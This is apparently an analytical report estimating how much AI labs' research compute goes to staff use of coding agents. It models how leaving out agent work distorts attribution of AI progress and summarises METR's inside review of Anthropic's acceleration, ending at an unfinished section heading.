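Without access to a company's logs, outsiders can estimate an upper limit on how much its staff use AI agents. The agents can't use more computing power than the company has for research, and outsiders can estimate that total from electricity use, cloud bills and, since October 2026, Anthropic's published accounts.

### How Epoch AI estimates each company's computing power

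Epoch AI's best evidence concerns OpenAI, which has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the number of chips from these figures. It assumes that each year's new capacity contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling about a quarter earlier, then divides the power by what each type of chip draws once installed in a server. It then converts the chip counts into Nvidia H100 equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second.

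Epoch AI gives each uncertain step a range of values. For example, it allows a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts includes cooling and other building systems, which would mean fewer chips. It then draws thousands of random values from these ranges to produce a median and an interval that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices. That gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from the power data. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000.

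The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because the main source is a competitor. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's own. Anthropic reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, 42% of OpenAI's bill. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less per chip because it relies heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google. Epoch AI also can't rule out an accounting difference.

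Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips, and it is hard to estimate how many of those chips the labs get. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This split doesn't show DeepMind's share, because the cloud half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models and the other half includes recommendation systems that have little to do with DeepMind.

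Epoch AI published these estimates for December 2025 in September 2026:

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

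Data on power and spending cover whole fleets, so these figures combine research, training and customer service. The width of Epoch AI's intervals would also make it hard to estimate staff use of agents separately. Its interval for OpenAI spans more than 900,000 H100-equivalents, so a use that took up 1% of the fleet, or about 17,000, would be too small to detect within that uncertainty.

### What went to experiments in 2024

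Spending data allow a somewhat finer breakdown. Epoch AI combined press reports on OpenAI's 2024 compute spending with its own estimates of the cost of final training runs for models released between spring 2024 and spring 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of it, or 10%, paid for the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work.

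That 90% is what remains after subtracting the final runs, though it is often taken as the share for experiments, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it divides. In 2024 it included little agent use by staff, since OpenAI's employees barely used coding agents until the second half of 2025. An analyst who repeated the subtraction for 2026 would include all of the agents' tokens in the remainder, where they would look like experiments.

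Epoch AI has since found that other companies also use most of their R&D compute for something other than final training runs. Its newer figures for OpenAI separate compute only into R&D and serving customers. R&D took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, down from about three quarters of its $6.8 billion cloud bill in 2024. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute still grew, to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI.

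### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's October prospectus and its 2 November amendment contain the first audited annual accounts of the company that outsiders have seen, along with unaudited results for the first nine months of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year, when that expense was nearly four times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), a profile for investors, reports $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone.

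The research share of this spending has to be worked out. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half and that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on "computing and infrastructure costs" for R&D. The $9.7 billion can't be compute alone, because it exceeds the company's entire compute expense. It is probably all R&D spending, including staff salaries and shares.

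If so, the two totals put limits on R&D compute. Even if the whole $2.4 billion went on chips, about $6.5 billion of the $8.9 billion would be left for everything else, mostly research. Chan and colleagues' capital share, the percentage of R&D spending that goes to compute, would then be between 67% and 92%. The true share could be lower if Anthropic books some compute elsewhere, for instance by counting the compute used to serve free users as a marketing cost.

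These totals include staff use of agents but don't list it separately. When a researcher has Claude debug a training run, the cost is presumably counted under R&D, along with the run itself. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that Anthropic also doesn't disclose how many tokens it processes for customers, what a token costs to produce, or how much of its contracted capacity is in use. They want American regulators to require such figures, with a common definition of a token, much as oil producers must report the average cost of a barrel. Knowing the cost per token would help outsiders convert usage from list price to cost. But Strauss and O'Reilly ask only for customers' token volumes, so employees' tokens would still be missing.

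Growth in compute costs is an unreliable measure of growth in agent use, because prices can rise too. Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% from the second quarter to the third, during the summer when agent use at OpenAI took off. But $5.0 billion of the third-quarter costs was for compute rented at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. If the short-term compute cost twice as much, and Anthropic had rented none in the second quarter, the amount of computing would have risen by only about a third.

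Anthropic also reports a ratio it calls compute efficiency, which *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes as revenue divided by the cost of all its compute. The ratio fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third. Heavier use of agents by staff would lower it, but so would a large training run, a price cut for customers or expensive short-term chips.

### A rough total for OpenAI

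OpenAI's usage figures are a better starting point because they cover only staff agent use. In mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used about $600 of inference a day at list price, and the member at the 90th percentile used about $7,000. An outsider needs the average to calculate a total, and these two figures don't determine it.

A common choice for quantities where a few people are far above the rest, such as incomes, is the *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of each person's use follows a bell curve. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the middle, so the spread σ and the average are:

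σ = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.2816 ≈ 1.92

average = 600 × e^(σ² ÷ 2) ≈ $3,770 a day

The average is more than six times the median. If 1,000 people each work 250 days a year, the total is about $0.94 billion a year at list price. If producing the tokens costs a third of list price, that falls to about $0.31 billion.

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, its president Greg Brockman testified. If half of that goes to R&D, as in 2025, staff agent use accounts for about 1.3% of the $25 billion spent on R&D compute. That split may have changed, but even if only a third goes to R&D, the share is still below 2%.

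The third is an assumption that Anthropic's accounts can partly replace. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion to earn $16.3 billion from customers in the first half of the year, so these costs were 15% of revenue. This matches the margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If OpenAI's costs were also 15% of revenue, its staff's agent use would cost $0.14 billion, or 0.6% of its R&D compute. OpenAI's margin may well be lower, since it has far more users who pay little or nothing. Epoch AI considered margins from 40% to 80% for Anthropic in 2025, and a 40% margin would mean costs of 60% of revenue.

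The number of people is a guess, and the number of days is uncertain because agents also run at weekends. Tunguz, an investor who writes about software companies, multiplies the daily figure by 365 and gets $2.5 million a year for a researcher at the 90th percentile. Using 250 days would give $1.75 million.

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Starting value | Alternative | Cost per year |
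|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | – | – | $0.31 billion |
| Average use per person per day | $3,770 | $940, the lowest possible | $0.08 billion |
| Average use per person per day | $3,770 | $2,200, if nobody exceeds $14,500 | $0.18 billion |
| Cost as a share of list price | One third | 15% | $0.14 billion |
| Cost as a share of list price | One third | 60% | $0.57 billion |
| People | 1,000 | 500 | $0.16 billion |
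| People | 1,000 | 2,000 | $0.63 billion |
| Days | 250 | 365 | $0.46 billion |

### The heaviest users

The average matters most, and it depends almost entirely on the heaviest users, about whom OpenAI published nothing. Under the lognormal curve, the top tenth of the staff account for 74% of all spending and the top hundredth for 34%. Someone at the 99th percentile would use about $52,000 a day. Steinberger's team, with its hundred agents and Fast Mode on, used about $14,500 per person per day, and under the curve roughly one in twenty of OpenAI's researchers would use more than that. This is possible at a company with no token limits, but it seems like a lot. If nobody went above $14,500, the average would be about $2,200.

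The formula's estimated average can also fall when the median rises. If the median were $1,200 instead of $600 and the 90th percentile stayed at $7,000, the estimated average would fall to about $3,100, even though the typical researcher used twice as much. With the 90th percentile fixed, a higher median means a narrower spread, which implies fewer researchers with extremely high use.

Other curves fit the same two percentiles but give very different averages. The Pareto distribution, which economists use to model large fortunes, fits them with an infinite average. Actual token use is finite, but the two percentiles only put a lower bound of $940 on the average. An upper bound has to come from other evidence.

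A tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute is a reasonable ceiling for staff agent use in August, unless OpenAI's costs are much closer to its list prices than assumed here. For use to reach that level, or $2.5 billion a year at cost, the average member of a 1,000-person research organisation would have to use $30,000 a day at list price, about twice as much as each member of Steinberger's team. With 2,000 people, the average would be $15,000, still slightly more than Steinberger's team. An entire research organisation, including project managers, was very unlikely to be using agents that heavily in August, when its median was $600 a day.

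The true figure may be well below the ceiling, judging by how long agents run. OpenAI's agents ran for 24.8 hours per human workday, so an average of $3,770 a day comes to $152 per agent-hour, more than eight times what Steinberger paid with Fast Mode. At 24.8 hours per workday, 1,000 people would generate 6.2 million agent-hours a year. If each agent took up a third to a half of a chip, as in imec's tests, and a chip cost $4 an hour, those hours would cost only $8 million to $12 million.

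That is about a thirtieth of the estimate from dollars. OpenAI's best models are probably much more demanding than the ones imec tested, and its running time may leave out helper agents. The lognormal average may also be too high. Each could explain a factor of two or more, and nothing published shows how much each contributes to the gap.

A similar calculation for Anthropic starts from the roughly 30,000 agents active at once in August on its busiest internal platform. By imec's figures, these agents would occupy 10,000 to 15,000 chips, which would cost $350 million to $525 million a year at $4 per chip per hour. That is about 1% of Anthropic's total compute bill, which ran at an annual rate of $39 billion in the third quarter. The share could be lower if 30,000 was a brief peak, or considerably higher if Claude needs a larger share of a chip than imec's models did.

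### A snapshot in dollars

In August 2026, OpenAI staff's use of agents probably took around 1% of the company's R&D compute. The share could have been several times higher or lower, but it was very probably below 10%, which is too small for coding agents to have already crowded out experiments.

The method is much less reliable for estimating growth. Tunguz reads a late-March median of $14 a day from OpenAI's chart. With the same formula and spread, that gives $22 million a year at list price, compared with $940 million in August. But OpenAI's early adopters may have been even further ahead of their colleagues in March than in August. If so, the total grew by less than the median did. The August rate also overstates what OpenAI spent in 2026 as a whole unless use kept climbing through the autumn. Changes in model prices distort the trend too.

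A total in dollars also doesn't show what the agents were used for or how useful they were. If the top 1% of users account for a third of the spending, the total could depend on ten people, who may have been running something valuable or may have left agents running by mistake.

A small share of compute doesn't imply a small contribution to research. At $150 an hour, the rate from Chen and colleagues' project, 1,000 researchers would cost $300 million a year, though OpenAI surely pays many of its researchers more than that. By the central estimate, its agents cost $310 million, so a small part of the compute budget could still be about as large as the research payroll.

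## How leaving the input out biases attribution

Even if agents use only about 1% of a company's R&D compute, leaving their work out can badly distort an estimate of why AI is improving. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the possible size and direction of the error.

### A formula for research progress

The model has two inputs:

progress = (effective research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

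*Progress* here means how fast a company finds better ways to build models. Effective research labour combines the work of researchers and agents. All three quantities are measured relative to a starting year, so a value of 2 means twice that year's level.

The exponents set how strongly progress responds to each input. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and doubling compute alone multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles progress.

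This is Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa used to convert researcher uplift into a faster pace of research. The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, not estimates from data. In his Redwood Research post setting them out, he also calls 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse, "somewhat plausible", and he expects the formula to hold only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. Cotra gives the two inputs equal weight, so labour alone must grow fourfold to double progress, compared with 3.5-fold under Greenblatt's exponents.

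The formula also leaves out the size of training runs. Greenblatt guesses that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and a third from more training compute. If the pace of finding better methods doubled and training runs kept growing at their old rate, overall AI progress would be 1.67 times as fast.

Spending data could in principle replace some of this guesswork. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard economic result: a company that minimizes its research costs spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that compute made up between 67% and 92% of its R&D spending. Both figures point to a compute exponent closer to 0.7 than to 0.45.

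But both include compute for final training runs, which the formula leaves out, and Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Pay also reflects the value of hiring more people, while Greenblatt's exponent is for making everyone faster, which he considers much more useful. So the spending data are a reason to take his lower exponent for labour seriously, but they don't show that it is correct.

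### A year in which progress doubles

Suppose that over a year a company doubles its experiment compute and increases its research headcount by a quarter, while agents make each person 1.6 times as productive. Effective research labour also doubles (1.25 × 1.6 = 2). With both inputs doubled, progress doubles too.

The effects of the three causes multiply, which makes it awkward to divide the credit. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each cause gets a share of ln 2, or 0.693:

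| Cause | Growth | Effect on progress | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | 2 | 1.37 | 0.45 × ln 2 = 0.312 | 45% |
| Headcount | 1.25 | 1.13 | 0.55 × ln 1.25 = 0.123 | 18% |
| Agents | 1.6 | 1.29 | 0.55 × ln 1.6 = 0.259 | 37% |

Without logarithms, the shares would depend on the order in which the analyst adds the causes. Agents account for 29% of the increase if they are added first and 46% if they are added last, because by then they speed up a larger team with more chips. The logarithmic share is a convention, but it doesn't change with the order.

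It does change with the exponents:

| Labour exponent | Compute exponent | Compute's share | Headcount's share | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 34% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 30% | 23% | 47% |

The company's records for the year can't show which row is right, because both inputs doubled and so every row predicts that progress doubled. An analyst with perfect data on all three causes could still put the agents' share anywhere from a fifth to nearly a half. The errors below come on top of that uncertainty. They are all calculated with Greenblatt's exponents, on the assumption that the analyst would have got 37% with complete data.

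### Agents mistaken for talent

An analyst who knows the formula, the headcount and the experiment compute but has no data on agents would predict that progress rises by a factor of 1.54. It actually doubled, which leaves a factor of 1.29 unexplained. This residual is 37% of the total increase on a log scale, and all of it comes from the agents' work.

An analyst who leaves out a company's use of its own models has to attribute the resulting progress to something else. If the company has just published a clever new training method, the analyst may naturally credit better ideas. If it has just hired famous researchers, the analyst may credit talent. The choice affects the forecast, because famous researchers can leave and rivals can't easily copy them, while agents improve with each new model and most rivals have their own.

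The residual would combine the agents' effect with other effects, so an analyst who knows about the agents could still misjudge their contribution by treating the residual as a measure of it. As Cotra points out, researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. If that made progress 10% slower than it would otherwise have been, progress would rise by a factor of only 1.8, and the analyst would conclude that agents had made people 1.32 times as productive instead of 1.6, missing almost half of the agents' contribution.

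The figure for progress is also uncertain, because it is usually a residual too. Nobody observes better methods directly. Cunningham and colleagues explain that analysts normally estimate them as the increase in models' capabilities that training compute doesn't account for. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some of these estimates by almost a factor of ten, and that much of what analysts call better algorithms may really be better data. Even a 10% overestimate of progress would raise the apparent effect of the agents from 1.6 to 1.9.

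### Chips that get the agents' credit

Analysts who don't want to rely on Greenblatt's judgement could estimate the exponents with a *regression*, a statistical method that finds the numbers that best fit past data. They would collect figures for several companies and years and fit this equation:

ln(progress) = a × ln(headcount) + b × ln(experiment compute)

The correct equation has a third term, 0.55 × ln(agent uplift), where agent uplift is how many times as productive agents make each person. If that term is missing, the regression gives its effect to whichever measured input moves with it. For compute, the result is:

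estimated b = 0.45 + 0.55 × δ

Here δ is how fast agent uplift grows with compute when headcount is held constant. In the example, uplift grows by a factor of 1.6 when compute doubles, so δ = ln 1.6 ÷ ln 2 = 0.68. If the same pattern holds throughout the data, the estimated coefficient is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.68 = 0.82, nearly twice the true value of 0.45. Statisticians call this error *omitted-variable bias*.

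More data of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the bias, because the estimate would converge to 0.82. A good fit to past data would not reveal the bias either, because compute and agents grew together.

The problem appears when compute and the gains from agents stop growing together. The analyst would expect the next doubling of compute to make progress 1.77 times as fast, but without a further gain from agents it would be only 1.37 times as fast. A government that used the estimate to decide on chip export controls would greatly overestimate how much the controls would slow a rival's research, unless they also cut off the rival's agents.

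The bias can fall on headcount instead. If agent uplift had risen in step with headcount rather than compute, the estimated coefficient on compute would be correct, but the one on headcount would be 1.71 instead of 0.55. Doubling the staff would then appear to more than triple progress.

Leaving out agent use can also bias the estimate downward. Agents and experiments run on the same chips, so among teams that share a fixed pool, the ones that use agents most may have the least compute left for experiments. With a δ of −0.2, the estimated coefficient on compute would be 0.34, and experiments would look less useful than they are.

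### Agents that get the chips' credit

Headcount is easier to find out than compute, so an analyst may look at progress per researcher. In the example, this rises by a factor of 1.6, because progress doubles while headcount grows by a quarter. The agents happen to have made each person more productive by the same factor, so an analyst whose staff survey gave that figure might take the match as confirmation.

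The match is a coincidence. Compute per researcher also rose 1.6 times, and if experiment compute had stayed flat, progress per researcher would have risen by only 17%.

If the analyst credits AI with everything that headcount doesn't explain, AI's share comes to 82%, more than double the correct 37%. This equals compute's share in the regression. Two analysts could therefore study the same year and attribute 82% of the progress to different causes, one to chips and the other to AI, because each has combined the 45% from compute with the 37% from agents.

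### Inference counted as experiments

So far the analyst has had the right figure for experiment compute. But a company that knows only how many chips its research organisation uses might count the agents' inference as experiments. Suppose this total doubles from 100 units to 200, while the agents' share of it rises from 5% to 20%. Experiments then grow from 95 units to 160, a factor of 1.68 rather than 2, and the agents' inference grows eightfold, from 5 units to 40.

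If progress still doubled, experiment compute accounts for 34% of the gain instead of 45%. Headcount still accounts for 18%, and the agents' share rises to 48%, which means they made each person 1.84 times as productive. The analyst overstated the contribution of experiments by counting chips that were running agents as experiment compute.

An analyst who also has a good estimate of the agents' work makes a different mistake by combining an uplift of 1.84 with a full doubling of experiment compute, which counts the agents' chips twice, as labour and as experiments. The formula then predicts that progress would rise by a factor of 2.16. Progress only doubled, so ideas would appear to have become harder to find.

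At OpenAI this error was probably still small in the summer of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues quote the July announcement of GPT-5.6, in which the company said that the share of its research compute going to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. If the share had reached about 1%, it started at around 0.01%. If total research compute doubled over the same period, experiment compute would still have grown 1.98 times. But if the share then rose from 1% to 10% during another doubling, experiment compute would grow only 1.82 times, a difference too large for an analyst to ignore.

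A separate line for inference would prevent the double counting, and Cunningham and colleagues include one in their model. They calculate growth in research effort as the average of growth in researchers, experiment compute and inference for research, weighted by each input's share of R&D spending. Their table of existing evidence gives a figure or a source for the first two inputs but has "No data available" for inference. They assume that inference's share is still low and leave it out of their rough calculation.

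Even with the data, weighting by spending could understate agents' contribution. Under this method, a 100-fold rise that ends at 1% of spending adds only about 1% to research effort, compared with 29% in the worked example. The method assumes that the company already buys the right amount of each input, so that the last dollar it spends on agents is worth as much as the last dollar on experiments. But a company that increases an input's share 100-fold in six months was probably using far too little of it at the start. The weighted average also measures the amount of inference but not the quality of the model, which is why Cunningham and colleagues treat improvements in AI capabilities separately.

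### With and without the extra chips

Agents can also lead a company to buy more compute. If they produce more ideas worth testing, each extra chip becomes more useful. An analyst then has to decide whether to credit AI or compute for the progress made with those extra chips.

Suppose the company in the worked example can't hire any faster and values each further unit of progress equally. It will buy chips until the last one adds just enough progress to cover its price. With this formula, the company therefore keeps experiment compute in proportion to effective research labour. Without agents, labour would have grown by a factor of 1.25, so the company would have increased its compute by the same factor instead of doubling it.

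| Situation | Labour | Experiment compute | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No agents, same compute | 1.25 | 2 | 1.54 |
| No agents, so less compute | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Agents, but no extra compute | 2 | 1 | 1.46 |

The second row gives the *direct effect* of the agents, with compute held fixed. The agents raised progress from 1.54 to 2, which is 37% of the total logarithmic increase. The third row gives their *total effect*, including the compute the company bought because of them. By this measure, they raised progress from 1.25 to 2, which is 68% of that increase.

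Both figures are correct. A company that wants to know what it would lose if its agents stopped working tomorrow needs the direct effect, since it would still have its chips. Someone asking how fast AI would have improved if coding agents had never existed needs the total effect. Anthropic's safety policy and Kwa's definition of AI's uplift to research both refer to the direct effect.

The same distinction matters in a dispute about how much AI has sped up Anthropic's work. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that extra compute bought in response to AI reduces AI's share of the speed-up from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

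The total effect is much harder to measure, because it depends on how many chips the company would have bought without agents. If it had signed its contracts years earlier and would have doubled its compute anyway, the total effect is no larger than the direct effect of 37%. If it would have bought no extra chips, the total effect is 82%. Crediting AI with everything beyond headcount therefore gives the correct total effect if agents are the reason for every additional chip, which seems unlikely at companies that were already expanding quickly before agents were useful.

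Compute also has a total effect, which includes its direct effect and its effect through agents. If more chips had caused all of the growth in agents' work, the regression's coefficient of 0.82 would be a fair estimate of the total effect of doubling compute. That also seems unlikely while agents need only about 1% of the chips, since a company could run just as many agents with fewer chips. But total effects can overlap in this way, so their shares can add up to more than 100%.

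In a still wider sense, AI pays for its own development. Cunningham and colleagues describe how better models bring in revenue, which the company can spend on chips for experiments, inference and training, and they call it self-evident that this is already happening. An analyst could include those chips in AI's contribution, but the measure would then reflect how well the models sell as well as how much they help with research. Tracing the money would also be difficult because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, these companies' budgets are funded more by investors' expectations than by current revenue.

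### If agents can't replace experiments

Greenblatt's formula assumes that a company short of compute can partly make up for it with more labour. Researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, for instance, or learn more from small ones. If they can't, extra labour is worth less. A more general formula includes this possibility:

progress = [0.55 × labour^ρ + 0.45 × compute^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

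Here σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute, much as Kwa's σ did for code and other work. At σ = 1, the equation becomes Greenblatt's formula. At σ = 0, the scarcer input determines the rate of progress.

Since both inputs doubled in the worked example, progress doubles whatever σ is. The differences appear when one input changes without the other:

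| σ | No agents, same compute | Agents, no extra compute | Ten times the labour, no extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.46 | 3.55 |
| 2.58 | 1.57 | 1.52 | 5.07 |

The choice between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2.58 makes little difference for changes as small as those in the example, but a large difference for a tenfold rise in labour, which is about what Cotra thinks Anthropic needs to keep AI progress at twice its old pace. At σ = 0.5, no amount of labour could make progress more than 2.22 times as fast without more compute.

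Dividing the credit also becomes more arbitrary when agents and compute are hard to substitute for each other. At σ = 0, the company needed both the agents and the chips to double its progress. The agents would have added nothing if compute had stayed at its old level, so the division of credit depends almost entirely on whether the analyst counts the extra chips the company bought to test the agents' ideas.

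*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to estimate σ. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other.

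By this reasoning, Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ is 2.58. But a test of a new idea may need to be nearly as large as the newest models to be informative, and those models have grown quickly. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute by how many experiments of that size a company could afford. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate implies that agents can largely make up for a shortage of compute, while the second implies that they can't do so at all.

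Neither estimate is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute for most companies and years and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This is a particular problem for the second estimate, because the assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run. The result then reflects changes in headcount and contains no separate information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

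The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate prices. With an adjusted price of compute, it falls to 0.89, which they describe as a similar result, although the estimate is now below 1 instead of above it. These companies also may not have paid market prices. Some of Anthropic's compute came through its partnership with Amazon, and much of the staff's pay is in shares whose value has changed enormously.

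Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that experts disagree sharply about whether compute would hold back AI systems that improve their own software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as hard to substitute for one another, but leaves experiment compute out of its model. Greenblatt thinks the truth is closer to σ = 1 than to strict limits from compute.

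Whitfill and Wu also assumed that AI did no research work before 2025. That was reasonable for their data, and dropping 2024, the one doubtful year, barely changes the results. It would not be reasonable for 2026. If someone repeated the calculation with newer data and still counted only people, the estimate would be:

estimated σ = true σ + (1 − true σ) × δ

In this case δ is how fast agent uplift grows as researchers become more expensive relative to compute. For any δ between 0 and 1, the error moves the estimate of σ towards 1. If the true σ were 0.2 and δ were 0.5, the analyst would estimate 0.6. Leaving agents out would make Greenblatt's formula look better supported than it is, and would hide a shortage of compute if there were one.

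An experiment would give better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be cheaper if AI agents supplied the labour. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Doubling the labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast at σ = 1 and 1.38 times as fast at σ = 0.5. Managers can't guess precisely enough to tell these apart, but they might well know if doubling their researchers would achieve nothing without more chips.

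## What investigators with inside access concluded

In autumn 2026, METR used internal data from Anthropic to estimate how much AI had contributed to the company's progress. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Three weeks later, Karthik Tadepalli argued that AI's share was below half, because Anthropic had good reason to buy more chips to test its researchers' extra ideas. Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up.

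### METR's access

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

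The data also included Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI sped up its work and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's summary (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR also didn't ask to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it relied on the company's records and on what employees said.

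### How much faster Anthropic's models improved

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate includes models that Anthropic never released, which METR placed on the same timeline as the others by the date each became available to most employees. Mowshowitz reports that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. The internal models make it harder to believe that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace, which an analyst could still argue from the public models alone.

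Other choices in the analysis matter more. Depending on how METR handled the data, its estimate ranged from 1.1, almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offers for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A third possibility is that Anthropic sped up and some competitors didn't.

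METR gives further reasons why the 1.9-fold estimate could be too high. Anthropic may have started fitting its models to the benchmarks, and its progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The best models also already get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, so the comparison depends mostly on the remaining questions.

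METR judges overall, partly from evidence it could not publish, that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them matches progress on messier work.

### Why METR credits AI with most of it

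METR reached the 80% partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the pace first picked up, but matter less now. The 80% therefore applies to the acceleration as it stood in October 2026, and AI's share over the whole year was presumably lower.

The positive evidence is harder to assess because METR had no decisive evidence of AI's role and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal Slack polls in October, some employees estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers little weight because people had not thought about them for long. METR's caution seems right, given how badly developers judged their own speed in its 2025 trial.

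METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". So if AI caused most of the acceleration, it did so mainly through people working with agents.

Uncertainty about the pace of progress also makes AI's contribution uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, then AI alone makes progress 1.67 times as fast when the total speedup is 1.9 times, but only 1.31 times as fast when the total speedup is 1.4 times. An error in measuring progress could therefore matter as much as an error in estimating AI's share.

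### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether the conclusions depended on the missing information. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR lists estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things it saw but could not describe.

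The missing estimates of algorithmic progress matter especially because agents and experiments are supposed to help researchers find better methods faster. Outsiders have to infer the rate of that progress from benchmark scores. But the full evidence might not have settled the argument, since much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

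Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. That split would not have shown how much compute went to agents or experiments, but an outsider checking it would probably have had to look at records that could show this.

### Tadepalli's reply

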